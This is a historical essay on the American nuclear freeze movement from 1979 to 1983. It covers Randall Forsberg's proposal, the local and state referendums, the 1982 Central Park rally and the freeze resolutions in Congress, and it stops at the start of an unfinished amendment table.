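# The rise and collapse of the nuclear freeze movement, 1980–1984, and what it suggests for AI pause campaigns

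## The arms race and the freeze proposal, 1979–1980

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each side could verify. In the early 1980s it gave rise to one of the largest protest movements in American history, which dropped out of public view within a few years. People are discussing the freeze again in 2026. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an article in The Nation, held the movement up as a model for opponents of the race to build artificial intelligence, and some campaigns for an AI pause now cite it too. Arms controllers have also revived the original idea, and the Arms Control Association (2025) asked the nuclear-armed states for a new "mutual and verifiable halt."

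### The two arsenals

In the early 1980s each superpower held roughly 20,000 to 30,000 nuclear warheads, according to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a mid-1980s National Academies review of the debate. The review also compares the two sides' strategic forces, the weapons that could reach the other's homeland. The Soviet Union had more missiles, and its land-based intercontinental missiles were larger and carried more warheads. The United States had more strategic warheads in total because it put so many on submarines and bombers. It also led in cruise missiles, which are small, accurate, pilotless aircraft.

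Whether this added up to parity depended on what one counted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* described "essential equality" between the two forces. Freeze supporters agreed, and added that each side could destroy the other's cities many times over, so a lead in one category meant little. In *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), the conservative Heritage Foundation counted new designs instead. By its count, the Soviet Union had deployed at least nineteen new or upgraded strategic missiles since 1971 and the United States three, and it concluded that the Soviet Union had a definite margin of superiority. But a tally of new models measures how fast a country is modernizing, not the size of its arsenal, and even critics who believed in Soviet superiority conceded that the United States had more strategic warheads in total.

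A decade of negotiation had not slowed the modernization of nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a second treaty, SALT II, in 1979, which set equal ceilings on U.S. and Soviet strategic forces but let each side improve its weapons within those limits. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal had called the talks a "game of disarmament," a phrase that Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, connects with the peace movement's view of them. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement versus Reagan*, identify the Senate Armed Services Committee's vote against ratification in the fall of 1979 as the watershed. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter withdrew even this modest treaty from the Senate.

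In 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which traveled by road and carried three accurate warheads. On December 12, 1979, according to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?*, NATO ministers offered Moscow talks on the SS-20. If the talks failed, the alliance would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The United States was also planning the MX, a land-based missile with multiple warheads, and the Trident II, a longer-range missile for submarines. News then leaked of PD-59, a Carter directive that included plans for limited and protracted nuclear war.

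### Why accuracy was frightening

A warhead that lands some way off its target still destroys a city but may well fail to destroy a missile in a hardened underground silo. As warheads grew more accurate, planners could aim them at the other side's weapons, which strategists call counterforce. Putting several warheads on one missile made such an attack advantageous.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 100 missiles in silos and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 50 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. So in a crisis each government has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants a war, and each knows that the other has the same reason.

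Short flight times make the problem worse. The Pershing II was to be based in West Germany, much closer to Soviet territory than any missile in the American Midwest. A government that fears losing its missiles before it has time to deliberate will be tempted to launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report an attack, and then a false alarm can start a war. The abstract of *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, a 1982 Scientific American article by Randall Forsberg, the freeze's originator, gives the risk of such errors as a reason for the proposal.

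The invented numbers leave out submarines, which neither side could reliably find and which carried a large part of the American force. They fit the Soviet Union better, since it kept more of its strength on land. Critics of the freeze nevertheless applied the same reasoning to American missiles. They argued that Soviet missiles could already, in theory, destroy much of the American land-based force, and that a freeze would leave this threat in place while banning the new American weapons meant to remedy it.

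This is a serious objection, and it does not depend on Soviet superiority. Some analysts who accepted parity still thought it unwise to lock both sides into forces that were already vulnerable. Freeze supporters answered that the Soviet Union would match any new American counterforce weapon, leaving both countries with a more dangerous version of the same problem.

### Forsberg and the "Call"

In the late 1960s Forsberg took a job as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she learned that test-ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered, according to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign. She went on to compile the institute's inventory of strategic weapons, entered the doctoral program in defense studies at MIT in 1974, and later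 founded a small think tank, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. In *Toward a Theory of Peace*, Matthew Evangelista and Neta Crawford trace the freeze to her discovery, through this work, that the superpowers developed, tested and deployed new systems much faster than diplomats could negotiate limits on the old ones. If that is right, arms control should focus on stopping the flow of new weapons.

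In 1979 several peace groups already wanted the United States to halt its nuclear buildup unilaterally. That December Forsberg addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition, and told the activists that if they made the demand bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." The historian Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed her, reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she began drafting a proposal by the end of the month. In April 1980 her institute and three established peace organizations, including the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee, published it as a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race."

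The proposal's central sentence calls on the two governments to adopt an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Santese 2023, *The SDI*, a study based on the movement's archives). The freeze would also cover missiles, and any new aircraft whose main purpose was to deliver nuclear weapons.

The ban on testing was meant to stop weapons from improving, since no military would rely on a new warhead or missile that had never been tested. Forsberg's allies expected another benefit: as years passed without test flights, commanders would lose confidence that their existing missiles could hit silos precisely. Deterrence would survive because retaliating against a city requires far less precision.

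The "Call" included production because a ban on deployment alone would have let each side stockpile weapons and break out of the agreement at short notice. Forsberg's later article extended the ban to the raw material for weapons, uranium-235 and plutonium. The ban on deployment would have kept the MX, the Trident II and the new European missiles out of service and stopped the Soviet Union from adding to its SS-20s.

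Under the freeze, existing forces would stay in place until the two governments agreed on reductions. Technicians could repair a missile or replace it with another of the same type, and a navy could replace each old submarine with a new one if the new one carried existing missiles. Some reactors might keep running to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, which crews have to replenish because its half-life is about twelve years.

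The four-page "Call" left some of these provisions unsettled. The National Academies noted that no authoritative, detailed statement of the freeze existed, and pieced its provisions together from the "Call" and the 1982 article. Forsberg left out non-nuclear air defenses and antisubmarine weapons, so the Soviet Union could have kept improving its defenses against American bombers while the freeze would have barred the Pentagon from modernizing those bombers.

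The rest of the "Call" argues for the freeze. It says the two countries already had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned 20,000 more, along with new missiles and aircraft that would "pull the nuclear tripwire tighter." It argues that a freeze would save a great deal of money for other uses and would be a first step, followed by reductions and an extension to other countries.

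### Why both sides, and how to check

Advocates wanted the freeze to be mutual for a strategic reason as well as a political one. If both governments halted at rough equality, neither would be at a disadvantage, but if only one halted, the other would gain a growing lead. Much of the later argument was therefore about parity, because a government that believed it was behind would expect a freeze to keep it there. The Soviet Union had already raised this objection in 1964, when it rejected a US proposal for a partial freeze on strategic delivery vehicles on the ground that it would fix the Soviet Union in an inferior position.

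The "Call" stated that a freeze on missiles and aircraft could be verified "by existing national means," chiefly satellites and other intelligence systems, and more easily than the SALT agreements. The second claim has sound reasoning behind it, even though a freeze covers far more than SALT did. Any new missile violates a total ban, whereas under a treaty with ceilings, inspectors must work out which type a new missile is and whether it exceeds the quota. A complete halt also shuts down factories, training and support equipment, so a cheat would have to hide activity at many points at once. Freeze supporters also argued that a cheat would gain little, because a few secret warheads hardly matter beside an arsenal of 20,000 or more.

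That reasoning works well for large missiles and for the big, well-known plants that make weapons material. Warheads are harder to verify because satellites cannot see technicians assembling them indoors, and the Reagan administration later maintained that even very intrusive inspections would give low confidence there. Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional charge, such as many cruise missiles and fighter aircraft, raised a similar difficulty. Forsberg's side suggested allowing only conventional versions, permitting one new aircraft for each old one, or leaving the vehicles out and controlling the warheads, which would again be hard to verify. Analysts who had defended SALT as verifiable doubted that either government would accept the inspections a complete freeze needed. The claim in the "Call" was thus strongest for missiles and aircraft, the weapons it named.

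### One demand instead of many

In the 1970s disarmament groups often campaigned against a single weapon, such as the B-1 bomber. Forsberg wanted a general halt instead. The "Call" explains that "the vast majority of the public avoid 'single weapon' campaigns" because these depend on technical and numerical arguments and ask only one side to give something up. To oppose the MX, a citizen had to have a view on silo vulnerability and be able to say what the Russians were giving up in return, neither of which was necessary to support a freeze. A general halt also had a military advantage, since a ban on one system leaves the money and engineers available for the next.

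Forsberg later told Time magazine, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. She thought committed activists could turn out thousands, but no major disarmament effort would succeed without most of the middle class. She believed complete disarmament was too remote to move these people, but they could imagine a freeze happening. The proposal attracted people whom peace groups seldom reached, including former CIA director William Colby and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy.

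Forsberg's research had convinced her that nuclear disarmament was impossible without deep cuts in conventional forces, because the United States relied on nuclear threats to back up its armies abroad. In mid-1979 she was still proposing two goals to the peace groups, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention. By December she had simplified the proposal by dropping the second goal. A majority could accept the freeze, but she thought it was insufficient by itself.

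### The plan for 1980–1984

Forsberg and the peace activist George Sommaripa drew up a schedule to go with the text. It ran from 1980 to 1984, a presidential election year, and had four stages, according to Wittner. The campaign would first win over the peace organizations, then seek the backing of major interest groups, and then run a broad public education program to convert what the planners called Middle America. It would take the freeze into electoral politics last.

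The order mattered because each stage prepared for the next. Peace groups could supply volunteers, and larger organizations could vouch for the idea to members who would never attend a peace meeting. Politicians would then face a public that had already made up its mind. If the campaign reached Washington too early, it would have to depend on politicians whose voters did not yet hold them accountable on the freeze. Forsberg came to believe that this happened.

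The campaign got ahead of its schedule almost immediately. The "Call" drew little notice at first, but local supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze question on the November 1980 ballot, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and won.

### Five things to keep apart

A plan of this kind assumes that persuading people leads to political pressure. Sometimes it does, but any of the steps in between can happen without leading to the next, and the history of the freeze is hard to follow without a separate term for each step.

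Support is the share of people who tell a pollster they favor a proposal. They don't have to do anything more, and the share can change with the wording of the question.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has raised it, or when they vote. A voter might tell pollsters in both 1982 and 1984 that she favors a freeze, but name nuclear war as the country's worst problem in 1982 and unemployment in 1984. Her support has not changed, but the issue has become less salient to her, so a candidate who opposes the freeze is much less likely to lose her vote. The freeze had support without much salience from the start. In 1980, the Massachusetts question passed in districts that Ronald Reagan, a longtime critic of arms control, carried on the same day.

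It is easy to mistake the amount of news coverage a movement gets for its size. In a 1987 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Forsberg recalled that in 1980 and 1981 people saw nothing about the freeze in the national news and assumed there was no movement, even though local groups were multiplying. She had a motive for making this point, since coverage had dried up again by 1987 and she wanted to show that the movement was still alive. But local ballots and petitions support her account, at least for the early years.

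Mobilization is what people do for a cause, such as marching, signing petitions, donating or going door to door. It takes time or money, so usually far fewer people mobilize for a cause than support it. Mobilization can generate attention as well as reflect it. The sociologist David Meyer describes nuclear weapons as moving in and out of public view over the decades, and he counts protest among the causes of periods of public engagement.

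Co-optation occurs when an opponent relieves the pressure from a movement by adopting its language, or a weaker form of its demand, without granting the demand itself. It can be hard to distinguish from a real concession as it happens, because a president who answers protesters by opening arms talks may be placating them or starting to give way. People used the word at the time. In March 1982, the day after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, the Washington Post ran a column by Joseph Kraft headlined "Reagan Should Co-opt Nuclear Protest."

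## From town ballots to the Central Park rally, 1980–1982

Randy Kehler, an organizer at a small peace center in western Massachusetts, came across the idea of a freeze in the fall of 1979 through Senator Mark Hatfield, not through Forsberg. Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, wanted to amend SALT II so that both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying strategic missiles. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, a 1987 interview, Kehler recalled thinking that he could talk to his neighbors about this, but not about the numbers in SALT.

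Massachusetts lets citizens who collect enough signatures put an advisory question on the ballot in a state senate district. Kehler started in January 1980, three months before Forsberg published the "Call." He worked with Frances Crowe of the local American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) office. According to AFSC, he already knew how to run a referendum from organizing against nuclear power plants. Their question asked voters whether to instruct their state senator to vote for a resolution requesting that the president propose a mutual moratorium to the Soviet Union and that Congress move the money saved to civilian uses.

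### The vote of November 1980

Wittner writes that the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, while Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, writes that 59 percent of voters in three state senate districts approved it. The official returns in Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980* match Cortright's percentage. The freeze won by 41,190 votes to 22,665 in the Franklin and Hampshire district, by 33,319 to 22,783 in Berkshire, and by only 20,570 to 20,195 in Hampden. The total was 95,079 to 65,643, or 59.2 percent of those who answered the question.

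The freeze carried 57 of the 62 communities, not 59. The higher number may come from someone confusing the yes percentage with the number of towns. The freeze lost in Rowe, Becket and Otis, and very narrowly in Wilbraham and the city of Springfield. Another 34,167 people voted that day but left the question blank, so yes voters were slightly less than half of everyone who cast a ballot.

The claim in many accounts, including Cortright's, that these districts chose Reagan on the same day is only partly true. According to Polidata's county figures, Reagan carried Franklin County by 698 votes, but Carter won Berkshire County by 2,395. A vote on nuclear power is better evidence that the freeze reached beyond the usual activists. Voters in the Franklin and Hampshire district also rejected a moratorium on nuclear power plants, by 32,373 to 31,934. More than 9,000 people must have voted for the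 freeze without voting for the moratorium.

### Why an advisory vote suited the campaign

The local committee ran a cheap campaign. It had 300 volunteers, handed out 60,000 leaflets and raised $15,000, according to *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo* (Santese, 2014), a thesis that draws on the campaign's archives. The money, about 16 cents for each yes vote, paid for some radio and television spots.

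The ballot also gave volunteers a reason to knock on doors. Kehler found that people were more willing to discuss the arms race when he told them they would soon have to vote on it. The vote made the issue easier for small newspapers to cover too, since reporters could write about the date, the two sides and the result without technical knowledge of nuclear weapons.

Organized opposition was scarce. The groups that attacked the freeze, such as the Heritage Foundation, were based in Washington and had no local branches to send out canvassers. Kehler remembered reporters complaining that they could not find a local resident to argue the other side.

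Kehler thought the vote's non-binding status did not explain why opponents stayed away, and he had a good counterexample. In a later referendum on a nuclear power plant in the same area, also non-binding, the utilities outspent their critics ten to one. The utilities had a business to protect, while few people in a town like Colrain stood to lose money if Washington and Moscow agreed to a freeze.

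Finally, one win encouraged others. In *Calling to Halt*, Nick Seidita recalls jumping from his chair in Southern California when he heard the Massachusetts result, and deciding that if activists could put the freeze on the ballot there, he could do it in California. Someone told him that state law did not allow a ballot measure on national policy, so he and his wife Jo, with help from a lawyer friend, rewrote their measure to require the governor to send the president a letter.

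### A national campaign with a weak center

The national press ignored the Massachusetts vote. Kehler called every major news outlet he could think of until three in the morning after the election, and they told him he had no story. Only The Nation and a few peace and religious journals covered it.

The result mattered more to the national peace organizations, which had doubts about the freeze. In August 1980 David Cortright, then head of the disarmament group SANE, who later wrote the review above, told a colleague in a letter that he was unsure the freeze would become a popular crusade for the middle class. Supporters had also failed that summer to get a freeze into the Democratic Party's platform. Santese judges that the Massachusetts vote probably established that the proposal could become a national debate.

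On March 20–22, 1981, about 200 delegates met at Georgetown University in Washington to launch the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Like Forsberg's earlier schedule, their strategy called for building public support before entering national politics, and they expected it to take four or five years. The delegates planned tactics for building that support, including more referendums, and left the later phases for another conference.

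They also argued about what the freeze was for. Some saw it as an arms control measure worth having in itself. Others, including Forsberg, hoped it would lead to a wider challenge to militarism and American intervention abroad. The conference kept the freeze as its only demand so that people who disagreed on other issues could still join.

The delegates created a national clearinghouse to circulate information and connect local groups, but gave it no power to direct them. Its organizers turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis, so that nobody would mistake it for a project of New York or Boston radicals. Kehler became its first employee. He recalled a first-year budget of about $40,000, most of it from a few wealthy individuals.

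The movement's weak center made growth easy, because anyone could start a freeze group without permission. According to Kehler, the St. Louis office could never print a complete list of groups, because another 15, 20 or 100 had made themselves known by the time one went to press. For 1981, the campaign reported activity in 40 states and petition drives in at least 20. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures in March, and legislators in Massachusetts, New York and Oregon approved resolutions of support in June.

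### What drew people in

The new administration's statements and plans about nuclear war drew many people to the freeze movement. Secretary of State Alexander Haig spoke to Congress about setting off a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes" if a conventional war broke out in Europe. In October 1981 Reagan told reporters that he could imagine the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons against troops in the field without either superpower "pushing the button." The administration drew up plans to evacuate cities. T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, told Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times that people could survive a nuclear war by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling dirt on top. He thought most people would survive if there were enough shovels. At the end of May 1982 the New York Times reported on a Pentagon planning document that set out how the United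 States might "prevail" in a long nuclear war.

The officials saw some of this as ordinary deterrence, reasoning that an enemy who believes you have a plan for fighting a war is less likely to start one. But a citizen who had never thought about throw-weight could easily picture a hole in the backyard. Catherine Cevoli, who became a volunteer, wrote in an essay for ZNetwork that hearing Reagan say "limited nuclear war" made her feel "like a woman who's heard from the stalker she thought was dead." In the same essay, Cortright says people spent their weekends handing out flyers "because we were scared out of our minds."

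The Reagan administration's rhetoric explains the size and timing of the movement much better than its origin. Kehler repeated a quip that the campaign doubled in size every time the president opened his mouth. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers and spent the 1980s campaigning against the arms race, told Cevoli that one could not assume there would have been a freeze movement under anyone else. But western Massachusetts voted before Reagan took office, and the "Call" was older still. The dissertation *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984* treats careless rhetoric as one cause among several, alongside higher military spending, the breakdown of arms control, the recession and quarrels within NATO. Huge demonstrations in European capitals in the fall of 1981 had also put the subject on American front pages.

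Physicians for Social Responsibility answered the talk of surviving a nuclear war by holding public meetings on its medical consequences and showing *The Last Epidemic*, a film about what a nuclear explosion would do to San Francisco. The doctors argued that medicine could do nothing useful after such an attack, so prevention was the only rational treatment. This moved the debate from missiles to injuries such as burns, which local doctors understood better than Pentagon officials did.

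In February 1982 The New Yorker published three long articles by Jonathan Schell, which soon became a best-selling book, *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell started from a 1979 congressional report on the effects of nuclear war and argued that an all-out exchange could lead to human extinction. Clergy preached about the book, and community groups met to discuss it.

Several Catholic bishops had already gone further than the campaign. In 1981 Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, urged warhead assembly workers to think about the consequences of their work. Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle suggested that Catholics withhold half of their federal income tax as nonviolent resistance. John Quinn, a former president of the bishops' national conference, asked the faithful to support the freeze. Wittner lists the Roman Catholic Church among the freeze's backers, but Cortright describes the bishops' collective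 position more exactly. Their 1983 pastoral letter called for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. This was very close in substance to the campaign's proposal, though the letter did not endorse it by name.

Most of the large Protestant denominations endorsed the freeze, as did the Synagogue Council of America, 25 national unions, the American Nurses Association, the National Education Association and the U.S. Conference of Mayors. Wittner counts hundreds of national organizations that endorsed it, many of which had never taken a position on defense before.

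Forsberg's plan had relied on organizations like these to vouch for the freeze, but some of the most impressive endorsements came late. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed it in October 1983. Wittner's total of more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures is from that November, well over a year after the Central Park rally. The movement was already famous by then, so these late endorsements are better evidence of how respectable the freeze had become than of what made it grow.

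### Vermont, March 1982

On one day in March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze. These meetings usually deal with roads and school budgets. In Cornwall, the freeze was on the agenda between a new furnace for the firehouse and the purchase of land for a parking lot.

Much of the debate was about whether a town should vote on the freeze at all. A retired colonel found it "pretty silly" for townspeople to give Washington advice about foreign policy, but admitted the idea was attractive. In Northfield, where the resolution failed by one vote, an opponent called it presumptuous to send the president a message on the subject. Supporters replied that a town meeting was the one place where they could be sure of a hearing. Both sides had a point, since Northfield's voters could say whether they wanted their government to try for an agreement but could not judge whether satellites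 would detect a hidden missile factory.

The Vermont votes drew the national coverage that the Massachusetts votes had not, partly because so many town meetings voted at once and partly because Reagan had been in office for a year and Schell's articles had appeared the month before. Reporters described a movement that had come out of nowhere, which irritated people who had been organizing for two years. Within days, Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield brought a freeze resolution to Congress, earlier than the campaign had wanted. Donors began calling the campaign in St. Louis to ask where to send checks, and when Kehler offered to write them a proposal first, they said they didn't need one.

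### June 12, 1982

The United Nations opened its second special session on disarmament in New York in June 1982, and peace groups planned a march to coincide with it. A week before the march, 85,000 people filled the Rose Bowl in Pasadena for a benefit concert. On June 12 the marchers gathered near the UN and walked across midtown Manhattan to the Great Lawn in Central Park. Forsberg and the physician Helen Caldicott spoke there, according to WNYC (2015), and Bruce Springsteen and Joan Baez were among the performers.

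Estimates of the crowd differ by a factor of two. Chapman and Kramer (1982), reporting from New York for a student newspaper, put it at more than half a million in *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally*. A week after the march, The Michigan Daily (1982) gave a range of 500,000 to one million. The familiar figure of 750,000 appears to come from the police, who estimated by mid-afternoon that more than 750,000 people were in the park, according to Leon's *1982 anti nuclear protests*. Later accounts often give a figure of one million, which may include people who were still on the avenues or who came and went during the day, but the basis for that number is much less clear, so "about 750,000" is safer. On any of these estimates, it was the largest political demonstration in the United States up to that time.

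Kehler said that calling the rally purely a freeze event would be a distortion, although "freeze" was the word on most of the banners. SANE and Mobilization for Survival helped to organize the day, and the sponsors ranged from the Southern Christian Leadership Conference to the National Lawyers Guild. Myerson (2022), in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York’s Central Park*, recalls being one of the organizers while leading the U.S. Peace Council, a post he had taken at the request of the Communist Party. A coalition this wide could fill Central Park, but it could not agree on one message. The freeze campaign had spent two years telling Republicans that the freeze was for them too, but the Christian Science Monitor's *A potpourri of protesters in New York* reported that many people grew bored or unhappy during several strongly anti-Reagan speeches and left.

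The petitions were a more even measure of the movement's reach. The campaign delivered them, with more than 2.3 million names, to the American and Soviet missions to the UN. Organizers had aimed for at least 5,000 signatures in every congressional district, and the total averaged about 5,300 per district. The names were certainly not spread evenly, since the freeze was weaker in the South, but by mid-1982 the movement was established in three-quarters of the districts.

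### The referendums of autumn 1982

Wisconsin voted first, in September, and approved a mutual moratorium by more than three to one, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. On November 2, nine more states voted on a freeze, and it passed in eight: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. It also passed in the District of Columbia and in nearly all the several dozen cities and counties that voted on it. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, reported an average margin of 60 to 40.

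| Vote | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Massachusetts, November 1980 | 95,079 | 65,643 | 59.2% |
| Wisconsin, September 1982 | 641,514 | 205,018 | 75.8% |
| New Jersey, November 1982 | 1,250,468 | 643,780 | 66.0% |
| Rhode Island, November 1982 | 169,660 | 119,453 | 58.7% |
| California, November 1982 | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 | 52.3% |

The New Jersey and Rhode Island figures also come from Ballotpedia's pages on those states' measures, and the California figures come from UC Law SF (1982).

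About a third of the American electorate lived in places where the freeze was on the ballot, though writers often say that a third took part in these votes. Some eighteen million people voted on it, more than seven million of them in California.

California was also the closest of these contests, even though its campaign was the most professional. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for media consultants and direct mail, and the organizers collected more than 700,000 signatures, about twice what they needed. Willens had them add an assurance that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. He also had them delete a passage about moving the money to social programs, after polls suggested that it might lose them close to ten percent of voters. Purists disliked the change because it removed the moral case against military spending. But the measure passed with only 52.3 percent,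 so losing even a quarter of those voters would have defeated it. New Jersey's version promised the savings to "human needs and tax reduction" and still won easily, but Californians had been through a hard-fought campaign, in which administration officials toured the state and Charlton Heston appeared in an advertisement against the freeze.

Arizona was the only state to vote no. Its measure would have required the governor to write to the president and other officials in favor of a halt, much as California's did. It would also have made the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday," in memory of those who died in combat, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*. That addition seems unlikely to explain the defeat.

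Politics is the more obvious explanation for Arizona's rejection of the freeze, as the state had voted Republican in every presidential election since 1952. But Montana and North Dakota, which had also chosen Reagan in 1980 and had missile silos, both approved it. Conservative voters could evidently go either way, and the claim that the freeze was nonpartisan was slightly overstated.

### What the votes could not do

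None of these votes required anyone to stop building weapons. New Jersey's ballot text, in Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, gave the secretary of state twenty days to send the results to Washington. Michigan's voters passed theirs as a statute, the Michigan Legislature's *Mutual Nuclear Weapons Freeze* (1982), which is still among the state's laws. But even a statute could not give a state the power to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

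The votes were also a poor guide to what people would give up for a freeze, because voting yes required them to give up nothing. A year later, voters in four Connecticut towns and in Concord, New Hampshire, approved more non-binding freeze proposals. That same week, voters in liberal Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected by nearly three to two an ordinance that would have banned nuclear weapons research there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'ayes' and 'nays' in state referendums*. The comparison is imperfect because the Cambridge ordinance, unlike the freeze, was unilateral. But the ordinance would have immediately affected people's work, which gave some of them a reason to fight it.

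The local campaigns trained thousands of volunteers and gave politicians a reason to pay attention, so Forsberg was too harsh when she later likened such a referendum to one in favor of apple pie. But repeated wins made a freeze seem closer than it was. Kehler recalled that after the rally, and again after the referendums, many supporters, especially newer ones, believed they were on the verge of victory. He admitted that he too had expected the popular will to become policy more directly than it did.

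After the November vote, the campaign put together a delegation to explain the result to Reagan. Kehler recalled that it included Forsberg, several scientists, at least one Catholic bishop and Coleman Young, the mayor of Detroit. They wrote to the White House, telephoned, and asked members of Congress to intervene. Eventually they received a one-paragraph form letter that thanked them for their support of the president and expressed regret that his schedule was too full for a meeting.

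## The freeze resolution in Congress, 1982–1983

Congress took up the freeze three months before the Central Park rally. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution on March 10, 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the House version. The resolution made essentially the same demand as the "Call," an immediate halt covering missiles and aircraft as well as the weapons they carry.

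Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, soon proposed a rival resolution calling for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels," which Reagan endorsed on March 31. Both camps could now say they favored a freeze, and the argument shifted to whether it should come before or after reductions. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman 1982), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the disagreement to the two camps' views of the military balance. People who believed the two forces were roughly equal wanted to freeze immediately, while people who believed the Soviet Union was ahead wanted to equalize the forces first.

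The order made a large practical difference because the Jackson–Warner plan let both countries keep building new weapons until they agreed on reductions, which might never happen. The plan looks like co-optation, since its sponsors used the movement's word, "freeze," for a policy that let the MX go ahead. But anyone who sincerely believed in Soviet superiority had a reason to prefer reductions before a freeze.

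### The defeat of August 1982

On June 9 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved, by 12 to 5, a resolution that praised Reagan's proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and did not mention a freeze. Two weeks later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 for H.J.Res. 521, which was much closer to what the movement wanted. It called for START to produce a "mutual, verifiable freeze," followed by reductions, and for the United States to approve SALT II promptly. The Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982) warned members that the freeze's rhetorical appeal was almost irresistible.

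When the full House debated the resolution on August 5, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute for its whole text that put reductions first and the freeze afterward. The House adopted it by 204 to 202. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the substitute would have failed.

The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. At least 69 of the members who voted for it had not voted for Broomfield's substitute. Some presumably wanted to be on record supporting some kind of freeze, even one that would begin only after reductions that nobody had yet negotiated.

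### A friendlier House and a more cautious text

Democrats gained seats in the November elections, and supporters tried again with H.J.Res. 13, managed by Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee. Santese draws on an insider account by Douglas Waller, who worked for Markey. According to Waller, Zablocki delayed the committee's vote until March 8, 1983, under pressure from the administration, which feared that an earlier vote would help the Greens in West Germany's March 6 election. The delay spoiled the campaign's plan to announce a victory to the roughly 7,000 activists from 47 states who came to Washington on March 7 and 8 to lobby. The committee approved the resolution on March 8 by 27 to 9, with four Republicans voting for it and one Democrat against.

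By then the sponsors had softened the text to win over two influential Democrats, Les Aspin of Wisconsin and Albert Gore of Tennessee. For Aspin, they added that the freeze must be consistent with "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet forces, and that nothing in the resolution should stop the United States from pursuing other arms control proposals at the same time. For Gore, they called for special attention to weapons that might give either side a first-strike advantage. Zablocki also tried to remove "immediate" from one clause because he worried that people would take it to mean a unilateral freeze, but his colleagues persuaded him to accept "immediate, mutual and verifiable."

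The "Call" had asked the two governments to adopt an immediate, mutual freeze. The committee's text called for "pursuing the objective of negotiating" one in the START talks and "deciding when and how" to achieve it, which made the freeze a goal for American negotiators. The 1983 text also no longer asked for approval of SALT II.

Some of this caution was unavoidable, because a bilateral freeze required an agreement with the Soviet Union, which Congress could not enact on its own. But the new wording made it easy for a president who disliked the freeze to pursue it slowly.

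### Six days on the floor

Supporters expected to win by 30 or 40 votes and hoped to finish in a day. Opponents, who knew they would probably lose the final vote, set out to amend the resolution until they could call the result a victory. The debate began on March 16 and took six days spread over seven weeks. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, puts the total at 42 hours, while Santese, following the Congressional Quarterly Almanac, gives about 50.

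The first day went badly for the freeze's supporters. Mark Siljander, a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment that would have given reductions the same priority as the freeze and let Reagan choose which to negotiate first. It failed by only six votes, and Jim Leach, the freeze's main Republican sponsor, voted for it. Then Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, asked Zablocki whether the freeze would allow the Air Force to replace its B-52 bombers with B-1s. Zablocki said it would, although the campaign had always maintained that a freeze covered bombers as well as missiles. In April he returned with a prepared statement that listed both aircraft among the systems a freeze would cover.

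Most of the later amendments again addressed whether a freeze should come before reductions and whether new weapons could be built in the meantime. Freeze supporters usually offered and passed a milder version of an amendment instead of just voting it down.

| Date, 1983 | Amendment | What it would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
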